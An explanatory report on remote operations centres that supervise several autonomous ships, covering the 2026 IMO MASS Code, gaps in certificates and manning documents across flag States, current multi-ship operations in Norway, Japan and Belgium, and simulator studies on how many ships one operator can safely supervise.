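# Remote Operators Shared by Several Autonomous Ships: Alerts, Manning Documents and Lines of Authority

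## What is a remote operations centre, and what changes when it serves several ships?

A remote operations centre (ROC) is a place away from a ship, normally a control room on shore, where remote operators run some or all of the ship's functions. The ships are called maritime autonomous surface ships (MASS), a term that covers both a cargo ship with a crew on board and one or two functions run from shore, and a ship that sails with nobody on board. One centre can serve several ships. Owners have reason to want this, since moving a watch from ship to shore saves little if every ship still needs its own full watch.

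The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted the *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* in May 2026. Most of the field's vocabulary comes from this code. References to it give the part and paragraph, so II/8.4 means Part II, paragraph 8.4.

Crewless and remotely operated ships are still few, though a growing number of trials have succeeded (IMO, 2026). Kei (2026) of ABS, a classification society that inspects ships against technical rules, writes in *MASS Momentum* that the industry now expects a range of supervised, autonomous and remotely supported operation, with people involved on board or ashore.

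### Who does what on a conventional ship

The master commands the ship, is responsible for the safety of everyone on board, and can overrule the owner's commercial wishes to protect safety or the environment. Deck officers take turns at the navigational watch, commonly four hours on and eight off. The officer of the watch keeps a lookout, follows the ship's position along the planned route, applies the collision regulations (COLREG) to other traffic, and calls the master when in doubt. The engineers keep watch over propulsion, electrical power and pumps. On many modern ships they leave the engine room empty overnight, and an alarm wakes the duty engineer if there is a problem. Ratings moor the ship, maintain it and help fight fires.

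The company is the owner or manager who has taken on responsibility for the ship's safe operation under the ISM Code, IMO's rules on safety management. It writes the procedures, finds the crew and keeps staff ashore to support the ship, but it does not stand a watch. The government of the flag State, which IMO texts call the Administration, issues the ship's certificates and the minimum safe manning document (MSMD), which states the minimum number and grades of people needed to run the ship safely.

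In this arrangement, almost everyone who decides what to do in the next ten minutes is on the ship and has only that ship to think about. In the preamble to the MASS Code, IMO acknowledges that its existing instruments are based on the assumption that there is at least a minimum crew on board.

### Which jobs can move ashore

At least on paper, a ship's designers can make many of its functions autonomous or remote. Part III of the Code covers such functions in navigation, stability, fire protection, search and rescue, cargo, anchoring and mooring, and machinery. Navigation splits into voyage planning, situational awareness, avoiding collisions and groundings, and following the route, and each part can be handled differently. A ship might have software to follow the route, a remote operator to watch the traffic and an engineer on board. The Code would apply to the first two functions even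 with the engineer there (I/2.3).

According to the preamble, a ship is a MASS if autonomous or remotely operated technology augments or replaces functions that onboard crew would otherwise perform. Automation alone is not enough, so an ordinary autopilot presumably does not make a ship a MASS, though the wording is loose and the flag State has to judge.

Remote operators may also keep a safe watch without being on the ship, or share one with the onboard crew if the lines of authority are clear (II/14.3). Existing watchkeeping rules come from the STCW Convention, the 1978 treaty on seafarers' training, certification and watchkeeping, which was written with a ship's bridge and engine room in mind. The Code therefore allows an Administration to treat the ROC as a location directly associated with the bridge, or as part of the machinery space, so that the same rules can apply to the people ashore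 (II/14.1.3).

Remote operators should hold qualifications no lower than STCW requires for their tasks. They should not be given tasks that they cannot carry out safely from the centre or that the Administration wants done on board (II/14.2.2). The master may also work from the centre, but only if nobody is on board the ship.

### One ship in the Code's terms

Suppose a small container ship, the *Alder*, crosses the Skagerrak between Norway and Denmark with nobody on board. The ship and the figures that follow are invented.

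An operator in a remote operations centre sits at a control station, which is the whole working position, including its computers, communication terminals and furniture. The control station contains one or more task stations, each a multifunction display with dedicated controls where the operator can call up and carry out tasks. The distinction matters more in a shared centre than in one serving a single ship, because an operator may have several ships on one display or may need to pass one of them to a colleague's display.

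The *Alder*'s mode of operation is defined by whether its functions run autonomously or are operated remotely, and whether people are on board. The mode can change during a voyage. The operator steers the ship from shore as it leaves harbour. In open water, the autonomous navigation system takes over and the operator supervises. The operator takes back the controls near the Danish coast. The criteria for each change belong in the concept of operations (ConOps), the document that describes the ship, its functions, its limits and the people involved.

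The operational envelope describes what the ship as a whole can and cannot do. The *Alder*'s might allow wind up to 15 metres per second and waves up to two metres, and require a working data link. It might also cap the number of other ships within six nautical miles, a limit the Code's guidance gives as an example. Individual systems have narrower limits, called operational design domains.

These layers determine what happens when things go wrong:

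- Fog blinds the cameras, but radar still gives an adequate picture. One system is outside its design domain while the ship remains inside its envelope. This is a degraded state, and the voyage can continue.
- The data link then drops below the required quality. The *Alder* is now outside its envelope and should enter a fallback state, a safer condition chosen in advance. Here it slows down and holds position in a waiting area. The ship should notify its operators that it is doing so (II/8.4.5).
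- If the *Alder* cannot hold position either, it is in what the Code terms an unsafe state, and contingency plans come into use.

A fallback state gives people time, but somebody still has to work out what happened and bring the ship back to normal operation. The operator also has a role during quiet hours, because under II/8.7.2 the people responsible for managing the ship's operations should always be able and prepared to take over from its autonomous functions. Under II/8.7.4, they should have ample time and enough information to understand the situation before they do. Both provisions are easy to picture when one operator oversees only the *Alder*.

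### What force the Code has

The Code is not mandatory. Its provisions use the word "should", and the adopting resolution invites governments to give effect to them from 1 July 2026. The Code covers cargo ships subject to chapter I of SOLAS, the main treaty on safety at sea. These are broadly cargo ships of 500 gross tonnage and above on international voyages. The resolution also invites governments to apply the Code to smaller ships as far as practicable. The Code does not cover passenger ships, cargo high-speed craft, warships or government ships on non-commercial service.

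Even for a ship within that scope, the Code applies only where the Administration finds the other applicable instruments impracticable or insufficient (I/2.1). It supplements those instruments, so a MASS still needs its SOLAS certificates and must still obey the collision regulations. A flag State can make the Code's provisions binding on its own ships through national law.

IMO wants a mandatory version of its autonomous ship code and has already postponed the target date. According to the Japan Ship Technology Research Association (JSTRA, 2026), a review of existing treaties ran from 2018 to 2021 and drafting began in 2022. The non-mandatory text was due in 2024 but arrived two years late. In 2022, the classification society DNV reported a plan for a mandatory code that might enter into force on 1 January 2028. By the 109th session of the Maritime Safety Committee (MSC), the IMO body in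 charge of this work, the target was adoption by 1 July 2030 and entry into force on 1 January 2032, according to MarineLink's *MSC 109 Advances Autonomous Ship Code*.

Those are still the official dates. IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session*, which covers the May 2026 meeting, notes that several delegations thought them unrealistic and suggested delaying entry into force until 2036. The working group conceded that 2032 was ambitious but kept 2030 as the target for adoption, accepting that the target might need to be reconsidered later.

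An experience-building phase is planned before the mandatory code, to collect evidence from actual use of the voluntary one. IMO did the same for its convention on ships' ballast water. The road map annexed to IMO's May report covers data collection, data analysis, and the drafting of the mandatory code together with a new SOLAS chapter XVI to give it legal force. Four summary reports and one comprehensive report on the data should inform the drafting, which begins in 2028. Late in the process, the committee is to assess whether the text is mature enough, and may then revise the date of entry into force.

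None of this has a working method yet. The committee agreed in May to hold the phase, but its working group ran out of time to discuss a framework. The next session, MSC 112, is due to discuss it, along with a reporting template and the specifications for a data repository. IMO's *112th session of the Maritime Safety Committee* (2026) gives the dates as 14 to 18 December 2026, so as of early December there is no outcome. If the session produces a framework, drafting in 2028 would start with perhaps a year of organised evidence, so the sceptical delegations' case looks fairly strong.

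The template's contents matter at least as much as the date. Shahbakhsh (2026), in *IMO's Autonomous Ship Code Experience-Building Phase (EBP)*, written for the industry body Shipping Australia, warns that evidence drawn mainly from narrow, promotional, tightly controlled trials could produce false confidence. Shahbakhsh wants reports of near misses and failed transfers of control, each recording where the master was and whether control was individual, shared, transferred or unclear. That list omits the number of other ships the operator was watching at the time, which ought to be one of the first entries for a shared centre.

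### One operator, three ships

Give the *Alder*'s operator two more ships, equally imaginary, on the same night watch.

| Ship | Flag | People on board | Master | Fallback state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Alder* | Norway | None | At the centre | Holds position in a waiting area |
| *Birch* | Denmark | None | At the centre, a different person | Anchors |
| *Cedar* | Netherlands | Master and three crew | On board, asleep | Slows down until the crew reach the bridge |

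Each ship has its own master, safety certificate, ConOps and operational envelope. A centre should have a separate ROC certificate for every ship it operates (II/5.3.1), so this one has three. It also has three manning documents and a joint watch plan covering all three ships. The ships share the operator, the screens, the room's power supply and the manager on duty.

At ten past two, fishing boats begin to gather ahead of the *Alder*. Two minutes later a cooling-water alarm sounds for the *Cedar*, and the wind around the *Birch* is nearing the ship's limit. No single ship is in much trouble. On a conventional ship, the officer of the watch would deal with any of these events and might not wake the master. In a remote operations centre, one operator watching all three ships has to decide which to look at first, and nobody is monitoring the wind while that operator studies the fishing boats.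 An operator who switches ships also needs time to understand the second ship's situation, and their knowledge of the first becomes outdated as they do so.

A colleague could take over the *Birch*, but would need a briefing from the operator, who is too busy to give one, and both would need to know exactly when the handover took effect. Suppose instead that the *Cedar*'s master wakes, calls the centre and wants the operator's full attention, just as the *Birch*'s master asks the same operator to turn that ship into the wind. Each master has authority only over their own ship, and the operator may work for a different company from both.

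The approval papers have a similar gap. Before approving a ship, the Administration receives a task allocation summary, which divides the work between people and machines in normal, abnormal and emergency situations. The summary should make it possible to evaluate the operators' expected workload (Annex 1, paragraph 2.4), but it covers only one ship. An estimate that the *Alder* takes up a third of an operator's attention on a quiet night may be sound, but it is of little use to someone who does not know what takes up the rest. The Code's model form for the ROC certificate also has space for the particulars of only one ship. The attached record has room for limits on the centre, such as the number of control stations, but no entry for the other ships that the same staff serve.

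IMO anticipated part of this. In paragraph II/6.4.2, it gives the example of a centre with operators approved for one MASS, and notes that adding a second ship may require a review of the assumptions behind the first approval. The Administration decides how much work to redo. This is straightforward when both ships fly the same flag, but when the *Cedar* joins the centre, the change affects the *Alder* and the *Birch*, whose governments had no part in approving the *Cedar*.

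The same difficulty arises when a certificate is withdrawn. If the *Alder*'s ROC certificate lapses, the Norwegian Administration should review the effect on the other certificates it has issued for the centre (II/5.6.2). In this example it has issued no others. The review does not cover the Danish and Dutch certificates for the same room, screens and operator, and II/5.6.2 does not require Norway to tell either government what went wrong.

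The three ships also share causes of failure. In a conventional fleet, engine faults and tired officers mostly affect one ship at a time, but a power cut at the centre, a bad software update or an operator falling ill affects the *Alder*, the *Birch* and the *Cedar* in the same minute. Two of them, both unmanned, may then enter fallback states together while the four people asleep on the third are still getting to the bridge.

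## Who already runs several ships from one centre, and how is the work divided?

Today's centres differ a good deal from the one watching the *Alder*, the *Birch* and the *Cedar*. Their ships mostly sail inland waterways or domestic routes, and most of the larger ships still carry crews. Few of the ships make the international voyages that the MASS Code covers, so most sail under national permits and inspections.

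A centre that runs several ships can divide the work in three basic ways. Each operator can have one ship, as on a conventional bridge. One operator can oversee several ships at once. Or a pool of operators can share a larger fleet, with a supervisor assigning ships to whoever is free. Engineering and navigation can follow different patterns, as they do in Norway.

Most of the public information about these centres comes from the companies that run them, their suppliers or their funders. In 2026 the position was roughly this:

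| Operation | In regular use | On trial or planned | Where the master is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Massterly's cargo ships, Norway | A bridge team on each of three ships, one engineer ashore for all three | Navigators, then masters, moving ashore | On each ship |
| MEGURI 2040, Japan | Two centres supporting four ships on commercial routes | A small mobile centre supporting all four at once | Presumably on each ship |
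| Seafar, Belgium and Germany | Captains ashore steering barges, often with a reduced crew on board | One captain handling several barges at once | Normally on board |
| Uncrewed survey vessels, several companies | Pilots ashore running one or more vessels | More vessels for each operator | Ashore |

### One engineer for three ships in Norway

Massterly, a joint venture between the technology supplier Kongsberg Maritime and the shipping group Wilhelmsen, has a centre in Horten, on the Oslofjord, that serves three electric cargo ships on short domestic routes. Kongsberg Maritime listed the ships when the centre opened. The container ship *Yara Birkeland* sails between a Yara factory at Herøya and the port of Brevik. The *Marit* and the *Therese* cross the fjord between Moss and Horten for the grocery group ASKO.

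All three ships still have people on the bridge, but none has a chief engineer on board. One chief engineer oversees all three from the centre, according to SINTEF's *This technology makes it possible to be a seafarer—on land*. SINTEF, a Norwegian research institute, works with Kongsberg Maritime on fleet management, so it is not disinterested. Kongsberg Maritime reports that the engineer can monitor and control each ship's power management, ballast water and deck machinery from a desk.

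Massterly added ships one at a time. Workboat365's *Massterly Reaches Three-Vessel Remote Supervision Milestone* dates the approval for one ship to July 2025 and for two ships per operator to October 2025. A trial with three began in February 2026, after internal testing. RINA's *Shifting the chief engineer role from ship to shore* describes a two-year trial, overseen by DNV and the Norwegian Maritime Authority, before full approval. The arrangement is therefore probably in everyday use while still on trial.

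One reason to move the chief engineer ashore first was that the work was already close to a desk job. Pål André Eriksen of Kongsberg Maritime told RINA that chief engineers already spend much of their time monitoring automation and control systems. Moving the role also left lookout and collision avoidance on board, which must have made approval easier. During the tests, the master and navigator stayed on the ship, in constant contact with the centre by radio and camera, according to MarineLink's *Kongsberg Maritime Gains Approval to Move Chief Engineer Role to Shore*.

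Kenneth Vestly, an ROC technician, worked the first shift with three ships. Vestly told Workboat365 that good tools helped, but that talking with the crews made it work. This is limited evidence from a company's own publicity, but it goes against the project's aim of bringing those crews ashore too. An engineer who can ask someone on the bridge to look at a pump has an easier job than one watching three ships with no crew aboard.

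The engineer may also work on board. In a Norwegian job advert headed *AUTONOMOUS SHIPPING*, the duties include looking after the systems on board, carrying out maintenance and overseeing a group of vessels from the centre. Candidates need experience as a chief, first or second engineer.

So far, one job on each ship has been replaced by one shared job ashore. According to Kongsberg, *Yara Birkeland* started with a crew of five, later had three, and was expected to have two once the technician moved ashore. The *Marit* has two people on board while it waits for final approval to cross with nobody on board. SINTEF says the next steps are to move the navigator ashore and then the captain. On a ship with a crew of two, the captain would then be the last to leave, which fits the Code's rule that a master may work from a centre only if nobody is on board.

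SINTEF and Kongsberg Maritime demonstrated the next stage, managing several ships as one fleet, in the Oslofjord in late May 2026. In their design, the shore crew normally sees only the most important information from each ship. If one ship has a problem, the screens change to show that ship in full. If several ships have problems at once, another shore crew takes responsibility for some of the work. This solves the problem with the *Alder*, *Birch* and *Cedar* only if a second crew is free, and paying for a reserve crew reduces the saving that justified sharing a crew.

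### Two shore centres for four ships in Japan

The Nippon Foundation, a private grant-making body, launched the MEGURI 2040 programme in 2020 to deal with crew shortages and accidents on Japan's coast. The programme's second stage has four very different ships (Nippon Foundation, 2026). The *Olympia Dream Seto* is a ferry for up to 500 passengers. The *Genbu*, a new 135-metre container ship, serves ports between Kobe and Tokyo, and the much smaller *Mikage* carries containers between Kobe and Nagoya. The *Hokuren Maru No. 2* is a 174-metre ship for wheeled cargo on a route known for fog and fishing boats.

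Japan's transport ministry inspected each ship as an autonomous vessel under Japanese rules. The first passed in December 2025 and the last on 25 March 2026, according to the Nippon Foundation's *World’s 1st Simultaneous Monitoring and Support for Multiple Autonomous Vessels* (2026). The foundation describes the ships as operating at "Level 4", a term borrowed from cars, which means that the system can navigate without human intervention in a designated area under certain conditions. Ships at this level can still have crew aboard. The foundation presents the technology as a way to reduce crews' workloads, and the president of the All Japan Seamen's Union welcomed it as such.

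The crews remain on the ships, and the people ashore support them by planning routes, monitoring engines and helping with navigation. The Nippon Foundation (2024) announced that the permanent centre had opened in July 2024 at Furuno Electric's headquarters in Nishinomiya to support four ships at once. The second centre fits into seven metres of a cargo trailer. A navigator follows the ships' routes from one booth and an engineer watches their engines from another, and the project planned to support all four ships from this centre (Nippon Foundation, *World's First 'Mobile' Fleet Operation Center Completed*, 2025).

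If one person sits in each booth, one navigator and one engineer cover four ships, which is more ships per navigator than any other centre here has documented. The comparison favours the Japanese project, though, because each ship also has a crew to deal with whatever the shore team misses. The foundation announced the first test of simultaneous support in March 2026, and by August it reported that both centres had supported commercial voyages. It has not made clear whether one navigator routinely watches all four ships or did so only in tests. *Study on Competency Requirements for Remote Operators of MASS* (Murai, 2026) also reports a separate monitoring experiment with four vessels, run on replayed data.

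The project chose shared support because, in its first stage, the autonomous system was in use for 97.4% of the outward leg and 99.7% of the return leg of a 790-kilometre round trip. A dedicated shore team would therefore have little to do on most days, so the project concluded that it needed to support several ships instead of one. It was also concerned about staffing voyages that last for months, and about an earthquake or flood disabling the only centre, which is the reason for the trailer.

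### A pool of captains on inland waterways

The Antwerp company Seafar, which steers inland barges from shore, comes closest to the pool of shared operators. Its Duisburg centre opened in 2024 with three workstations for remote operators, who act as skippers, and a fourth for a traffic controller. According to Cyprus Shipping News' *Germany’s first centre for remote-controlled inland navigation opened* (2024), the controller follows all the vessels' movements in the background and is the main point of contact. Someone must also assign barges to skippers, but the article does not mention whether the controller does this.

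The company's Antwerp centre is larger. Business in Antwerp's *Semi-autonomous inland shipping* reports that it opened in early 2022 with six control stations, two traffic-control positions and capacity for 20 vessels, with 12 in operation. Captains can take vessels in turn, because a barge that is loading, moored for the night or under its own crew's control needs no captain ashore. Six stations can therefore serve 20 vessels without each captain steering three at once. Seafar's advert for a *Captain/Operator* fits this reading, as it describes a certified captain who steers different barges, from 38 to 110 metres long, and works with the crew on board.

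Seafar advertises in *Operating vessels from shore control center* that one licensed operator can manage several vessels simultaneously. Kia's 2026 presentation, *Scaling Remote Operations in Inland Shipping*, lists the change from single-vessel to multi-vessel work among the adjustments people are having to make. Neither source gives a number of vessels per captain, and both come from Seafar itself.

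Kia also reports more than 55 vessels equipped and over 25,000 operating hours. The company started with one ship in early 2020, according to Seafar (2021). If these are hours of remote operation, they average out to about half a ship at any given moment over those six years, though recent years must have been busier. The number of vessels equipped is still a poor guide to how many barges the captains in Antwerp handle on a typical day.

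Seafar pools captains because they are in short supply, and it also hopes to cut crew costs. How far it can reduce crews depends on the waterway. Splash247's *Seafar starts up Germany's first remote-controlled inland waterway shipping centre* reports that in Germany the project equipped five vessels for a test phase and obtained test permits on the lower Rhine. Kia complains that requirements vary between authorities, that the rules assume people on board and that the centres themselves have no regulatory framework.

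The Dutch position is more cautious. Rijkswaterstaat, the national waterways agency, commissioned a risk study from the research institute MARIN, published as *Exploration of safety risks in remote controlled sailing*. Schipper and Hijdra (2025) found only one company able to offer remote control on Dutch inland waters, with a few ships permitted to sail that way as experiments. They assumed that the boatmaster, the inland equivalent of a master, remains responsible while any crew are on board, even when someone ashore is steering. They concluded that a competent operator must stay in the wheelhouse until a vessel can reliably hold a safe position or track by itself after losing its data connection.

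This considerably weakens the case for a pool. If somebody qualified has to sit in the wheelhouse anyway, the captain ashore is an extra person on the watch. As a possible solution, Schipper and Hijdra suggest a formal qualification below boatmaster for the person on board, but they recommend more research before anyone adopts it.

### Survey vessels with nobody on board

Seabed-mapping companies have gone further in removing crews from their vessels, which are mostly small and carry no cargo. XOCEAN sent five uncrewed surface vessels (USVs) to the Isles of Scilly for the UK Hydrographic Office, while pilots and surveyors watched them from shore around the clock. The Office's *plotting a safe course for autonomous vessels* (2024) describes the survey but not how the pilots divided up the five vessels. The master also works ashore. XOCEAN's advert for *Vessel Masters / USV (Uncrewed Surface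 Vessel) Pilots* gives the USV master overriding authority on safety and pollution, much as on a conventional ship. The job is advertised as remote work in the UK or Ireland, so the people running one survey may not be in the same room.

Ocean Infinity operates both uncrewed vessels and ships with reduced crews. Haagensen (2026), an Ocean Infinity executive, writes in *Operating Without People at Sea Doesn’t Mean Operating Without People* that a small team ashore oversees several of the company's uncrewed surveillance vessels in the Middle East. He gives no ratio of vessels to operators. On the company's large survey ships, a reduced crew stays on board while specialists ashore operate equipment and check data. The company's job titles and equipment remain similar to those on a ship's bridge. In *From Concept to Reality*, Pletschke (2022) wrote as a "Chief Vessel Operator" and described consoles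 with all the navigation capabilities of a standard merchant ship's watch.

The industry is only now beginning to move from one operator per vessel to operators who oversee several, according to Gilissen's *Scaling the Uncrewed Fleet* (2026). New centres are planning for this. OMS Group opened one in Singapore in September 2026, with certified master mariners as pilots and a continuous watch (MarineLink, *OMS Group Opens Remote Operations Centre in Singapore*, 2026). The centre passed an inspection against the marine contractors' association's recommended practice, but operating several uncrewed surface vessels in different places was presented at the opening event as something for the future.

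Massterly navigates the 24-metre Reach Remote vessels, while their owner, Reach Subsea, controls the underwater robots and handles the survey data, according to the trade publisher Riviera. *Reach Remote 1* started work in April 2025 with a support ship nearby so that people could watch it directly. The Norwegian Maritime Authority required extensive reports and risk assessments before it allowed the vessel to sail alone. The vessel's first solo departure was on 11 October 2025.

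Kongsberg Maritime reports that *Reach Remote 2* works off Australia and now flies the Australian flag. Massterly's business therefore already spans two flags, though the same navigators may not handle both vessels. Morten Ingebretsen of Kongsberg Maritime told SINTEF that when a ship has a problem, the fleet system's screens switch to the same view operators already have for *Reach Remote 1*, which suggests that this vessel gets an operator's full attention.

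### How sharing works in practice

*Human Factors Challenges in Future Remote Operations for Electrified Short-Sea Ro-Ro Ferries* (Man and Persson, 2026) describes some of these workplaces without relying on a centre's publicity. Man and Persson visited ships and shore centres, mainly in Nordic ferry operations, and gathered information from 44 maritime professionals, 27 of whom had navigational backgrounds. Both researchers work for ABB, a supplier of industrial technology, so they are not entirely outside the industry. They caution that many centres are still developing and that some of what people told them was based more on expectation than experience.

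At one centre, when an operator is busy with a critical event on one ship, a backup operator temporarily monitors the rest of the fleet. This is a working version of the reserve crew in the Norwegian design. Participants thought it could be fragile with more ships. The backup has to be free and know what the other ships are doing, and a larger fleet means more to know and a greater chance that a second ship needs help.

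Another operator planned to have two navigators and one engineer for four to six ships. That is two or three ships per navigator and four to six per engineer, so this company, like Massterly, expected engineers to cover more ships than navigators. Engineers at one operation centre said they already spent a lot of time working out with the crew on board what had been happening before a problem arose. A count of ships per person doesn't include that time.

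Staff also disagreed about who should have authority over manoeuvring. Some navigators wanted people on board to keep it for now, while a fleet engineer thought the centre should have it from the start. One centre had up to 13 screens at each workstation. On one site visit, Man and Persson saw the connection to a ship drop out.

One centre operator said its business case depended largely on reducing crews, which it estimated account for 50 to 60 percent of operating costs on short routes. Requirements to keep people on board undermine that case, but they also provide a margin of safety while shore teams learn, so the regulators' caution seems reasonable. As a result, companies are now gaining experience mostly with ships that still have someone on board to call.

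Published incidents are few and fairly mild. Kongsberg Maritime says that seagulls nesting on the satellite antennas of *Reach Remote 1* occasionally disrupted its connection. Schipper and Hijdra had too little data on accidents and reliability to calculate probabilities. They did obtain operating data from an unnamed supplier for one Rhine cargo vessel over about five months, during which shore operators had control for seven hours and one minute.

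## How many ships can one operator supervise?

Nobody has established how many ships one operator can safely supervise. One Nordic company's staffing plan allowed for two or three ships per navigator and up to six per engineer. Researchers have mostly compared one ship with three, and occasionally tested four or six. Most of them found that extra ships make the work harder.

### Where the figure of six came from

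The figure of six ships per operator comes from MUNIN, a European research project on unmanned cargo ships that reported in 2015. Under its plan, the operator spends five minutes actively checking each ship and then passively watches all six for half an hour (Arholm, 2019, *Enhancing operator situational awareness through enhanced design of Shore Control Centre interface*, master's thesis, Leiden University). MUNIN did not explain how it chose or tested these numbers, and it marked the results as inconclusive.

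The *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (2025) describes another version of the six-ship idea, in which each ship gets about ten minutes of the operator's time per hour, in open sea with little traffic. This leaves no time for surprises, whereas the first version leaves half of each hour free. The review adds that current displays barely support monitoring even one uncrewed ship.

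The early trials provide useful evidence about screens, but they were too small to compare one fleet size with another. Man, Lundh and colleagues (2015), in *From desk to field*, took four master mariners and a ship's engineer through MUNIN scenarios and found parts of the design that needed work before operators could follow the ships properly. Man, Weber and colleagues (2018), in *Human factor issues during remote ship monitoring tasks*, gave six people a prototype built on a complete ship's bridge system. The participants still ran into the limits of their own perception, even though the researchers assumed that each component was reliable.

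### Workload, awareness and vigilance

Three ideas recur in the newer experiments. The first is workload, the demand that a task makes on a person. Researchers usually measure it with NASA-TLX, a questionnaire on which people rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and their own performance. Some also measure heart rate or other signs of strain.

Situational awareness means knowing what is going on. The engineer Mica Endsley divides it into perceiving things, understanding what they mean and foreseeing what they will do next. An operator might see a dot on the *Alder*'s chart, recognise it as a fishing boat and realise that it will cross the ship's track in eight minutes. An operator who has just switched over from the *Birch* may have seen the dot but not yet worked out what it is or where it is going.

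Vigilance is the ability to keep noticing rare events. In a classic 1950 experiment, which Arholm describes, Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a clock that occasionally skipped a second. Their performance fell sharply after about half an hour. Watching an autonomous ship in open water is a similar task.

### One ferry or three

The largest of the experiments, reported in *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels* (Veitch, Alsos and colleagues, 2024), took place at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology in Trondheim. Half of the 32 participants were licensed navigators and half were regular video gamers. Participants supervised either one or three simulated ferries for either 5 or 30 minutes before something went wrong, then had either 20 or 60 seconds to act, with or without a decision support system.

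Each participant dealt with two emergencies. In the first, the automation detected the problem and handed over control. In the second, the participant had to notice the problem and take control unprompted. People performed worse when they supervised three ferries, had less time or lacked decision support. Half an hour of watching affected how bored they were but changed their performance only slightly. Neither navigators nor gamers did better overall.

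Cheng, Veitch and colleagues (2024), in *Analysis of human errors in human-autonomy collaboration in autonomous ships operations*, used data from the same experiment to study how takeovers fail. The simulated ferry was 8.4 metres long and crossed a 100-metre canal at three knots. The ferry stopped to let one boat pass, but this left it in the path of a second boat, and the automation could not cope with both. Unless the operator switched to manual control and steered clear, the second boat would hit the ferry.

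With 60 seconds available, the operators took control in time in every run. With 20 seconds, the share of runs in which they managed it varied a great deal:

| | Warning from the system | No warning |
|---|---|---|
| One ferry, lighter traffic | 100% | 75% |
| Three ferries, heavier traffic | 75% | 0% |

Averaged over the other conditions, the chance of a failed takeover was about 6% with one ferry and 31% with three. The warning helped most when the operator had the most to watch, which is a good reason to spend money on alerts before adding ships.

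A higher supervisory load delayed operators in taking control, but Cheng and colleagues found no significant effect on how well they handled the ferry afterwards. This makes sense because an operator who has taken control is steering only one ferry. The extra time is spent finding out which ferry needs help. In a real centre, the other two ferries would meanwhile sail on unwatched, and measurements of the endangered ferry don't capture that.

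Operators with one ferry had fewer than ten other boats to monitor, while those with three ferries had fifteen, so some of the difference may come from the traffic rather than the number of ferries. Each percentage in the table is also based on a handful of runs, so one or two different outcomes could change 75% to 50%.

The result for gamers shows how unsettled findings from a sample this small can be. An earlier version of the paper, with the same title (Veitch, Alsos and Cheng, 2023), reported that skill mattered in combination with the number of ferries and the decision support, and favoured the gamers. The published version found no advantage for either group.

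The time limits don't apply to cargo ships either. A container ship in open water usually has minutes of warning, but it also takes much longer to stop or turn. In *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover*, Wróbel, Formela and colleagues used expert judgement to estimate how long an operator needs to take control of an ocean-going merchant ship safely. Measurements from real takeovers would be better, but few exist.

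### Three and six cargo ships

Two papers at the 2023 European Safety and Reliability Conference (ESREL) deal with larger vessels. Kaarstad, Braseth and colleagues (2023) ran two simulator exercises for *Cognitive Workload when Novices and Experts Supervise Autonomous Ships*, with gamers as novices and navigators as experts. Workload was higher with three ships than with one. Display design also affected how well navigators understood the situation, and some designs were particularly difficult for novices.

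The same four researchers, two of them from Kongsberg Maritime, used eye-tracking glasses in a related exercise. In *Proposed method for analysis of eye tracking data from unmanned ship operation* (Høstmark, Strømmen and colleagues, 2023), eight experienced navigators watched a roughly 12-minute recording of three cargo ships crossing the Oslofjord. They couldn't steer the ships, so they said aloud what they would have done.

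Eye-tracking data from six participants were usable. Five of the six spent most of their time looking at the map and less on the video from the ships. When a leisure boat came onto a collision course with one ship, five of the six focused closely on that encounter. Less than a minute after it ended, another of the three ships in the recording ran into a dock at 10 knots. An operator still focused on the first ship could miss the danger to the second, and Høstmark and colleagues want more research on whether supervising several ships causes tunnel vision.

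Arholm's experiment is the only one here to compare one, three and six ships. It used the first version of the shore control simulator at MARIN, the Dutch research institute. Thirteen men aged 21 to 72, all with some experience of navigation, supervised medium-sized ships off the Netherlands and Barcelona. Four men had one ship each, four had three and five had six. Each man worked through four 30-minute sessions, three of which included an incident: another ship breaking the collision regulations, a vessel suddenly appearing on the chart, or a rudder failure.

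In the results below, a higher number is worse in every column.

| Ships | Reported workload | Reported lack of awareness | Average reaction time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.80 | 1.82 | 37 seconds |
| 3 | 2.58 | 2.55 | 25 seconds |
| 6 | 2.66 | 2.61 | 52 seconds |

Almost all of the increase in workload came between one ship and three, with very little added between three and six. This does not show that a centre with three ships could just as well have six, because only the differences between one ship and six were statistically significant, and groups of four or five people are too small to show how workload rises with fleet size. The system itself may have limited the operators, since Arholm concluded that it failed to support awareness of more than one vessel.

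That system gave operators little help. Arholm left out audible alarms and pop-up messages to stop people relying on them too much. Because of technical problems, the status display could only change colour when something was wrong, and the operator then had to find the fault. A centre with good alerts might do considerably better.

The groups did not differ significantly in reaction time or in the distance they kept from other vessels. Participants who felt more aware thought they had performed better, but they did not keep significantly further from danger. This is a problem for the whole field, because questionnaires are the easiest data to collect but an operator's confidence is a poor indicator of whether ships pass at a safe distance.

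### Four ships, and one captain with ten ferries

Japan's MEGURI 2040 programme is unusual in testing how one person monitors four ships at once. Murai (2026) presented the experiment in *Multi-vessel Monitoring* in June 2026. In six scenarios over two days, an experienced captain watched replayed voyages of four vessels, with charts, navigation data and sound from inside and outside the ships, while sensors recorded the captain's eye movements, heart activity and body movement.

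Where the captain looked depended on how crowded the waters were, but mental workload stayed stable. This is the most encouraging result for having one navigator cover four ships, but the evidence is weak. Murai gives no number of participants, so the result may rest on one person, and a captain watching a replay cannot cause a collision. Murai adds that operators need experience of their own ship and of the sea area, which will be hard to guarantee at a centre serving many ships on many routes.

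The Japanese version of Murai's slides lists the skills operators need. They should know how monitoring causes fatigue and be able to decide which ship has priority. They should also understand that each instrument's data arrive with a different delay, and be able to combine the data into one picture of the ship. An operator supervising four ships has to keep four such pictures up to date.

Maehata, Suzuki and colleagues (2026), in *遠隔操船における複数隻監視の基礎的研究* ("A Basic Study of Multi-Ship Monitoring in Remote Ship Handling"), compared people's decisions in a simulator when they monitored one vessel and when they monitored several. Safe collision avoidance depended both on the first decision and on reassessing it as the traffic changed. An operator who makes a sound decision for the *Alder* and then turns to the *Birch* may miss a change in traffic that makes the earlier decision unsafe.

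Larger numbers in other recent work need careful reading. *Foundation models on the bridge* (2025) describes a sea trial in which five participants took control of a real research vessel. They were told to act as a captain responsible for ten ferries and to step in when one had a problem. Because the trial tested the takeover of only one vessel, it offers no evidence that one captain can manage ten.

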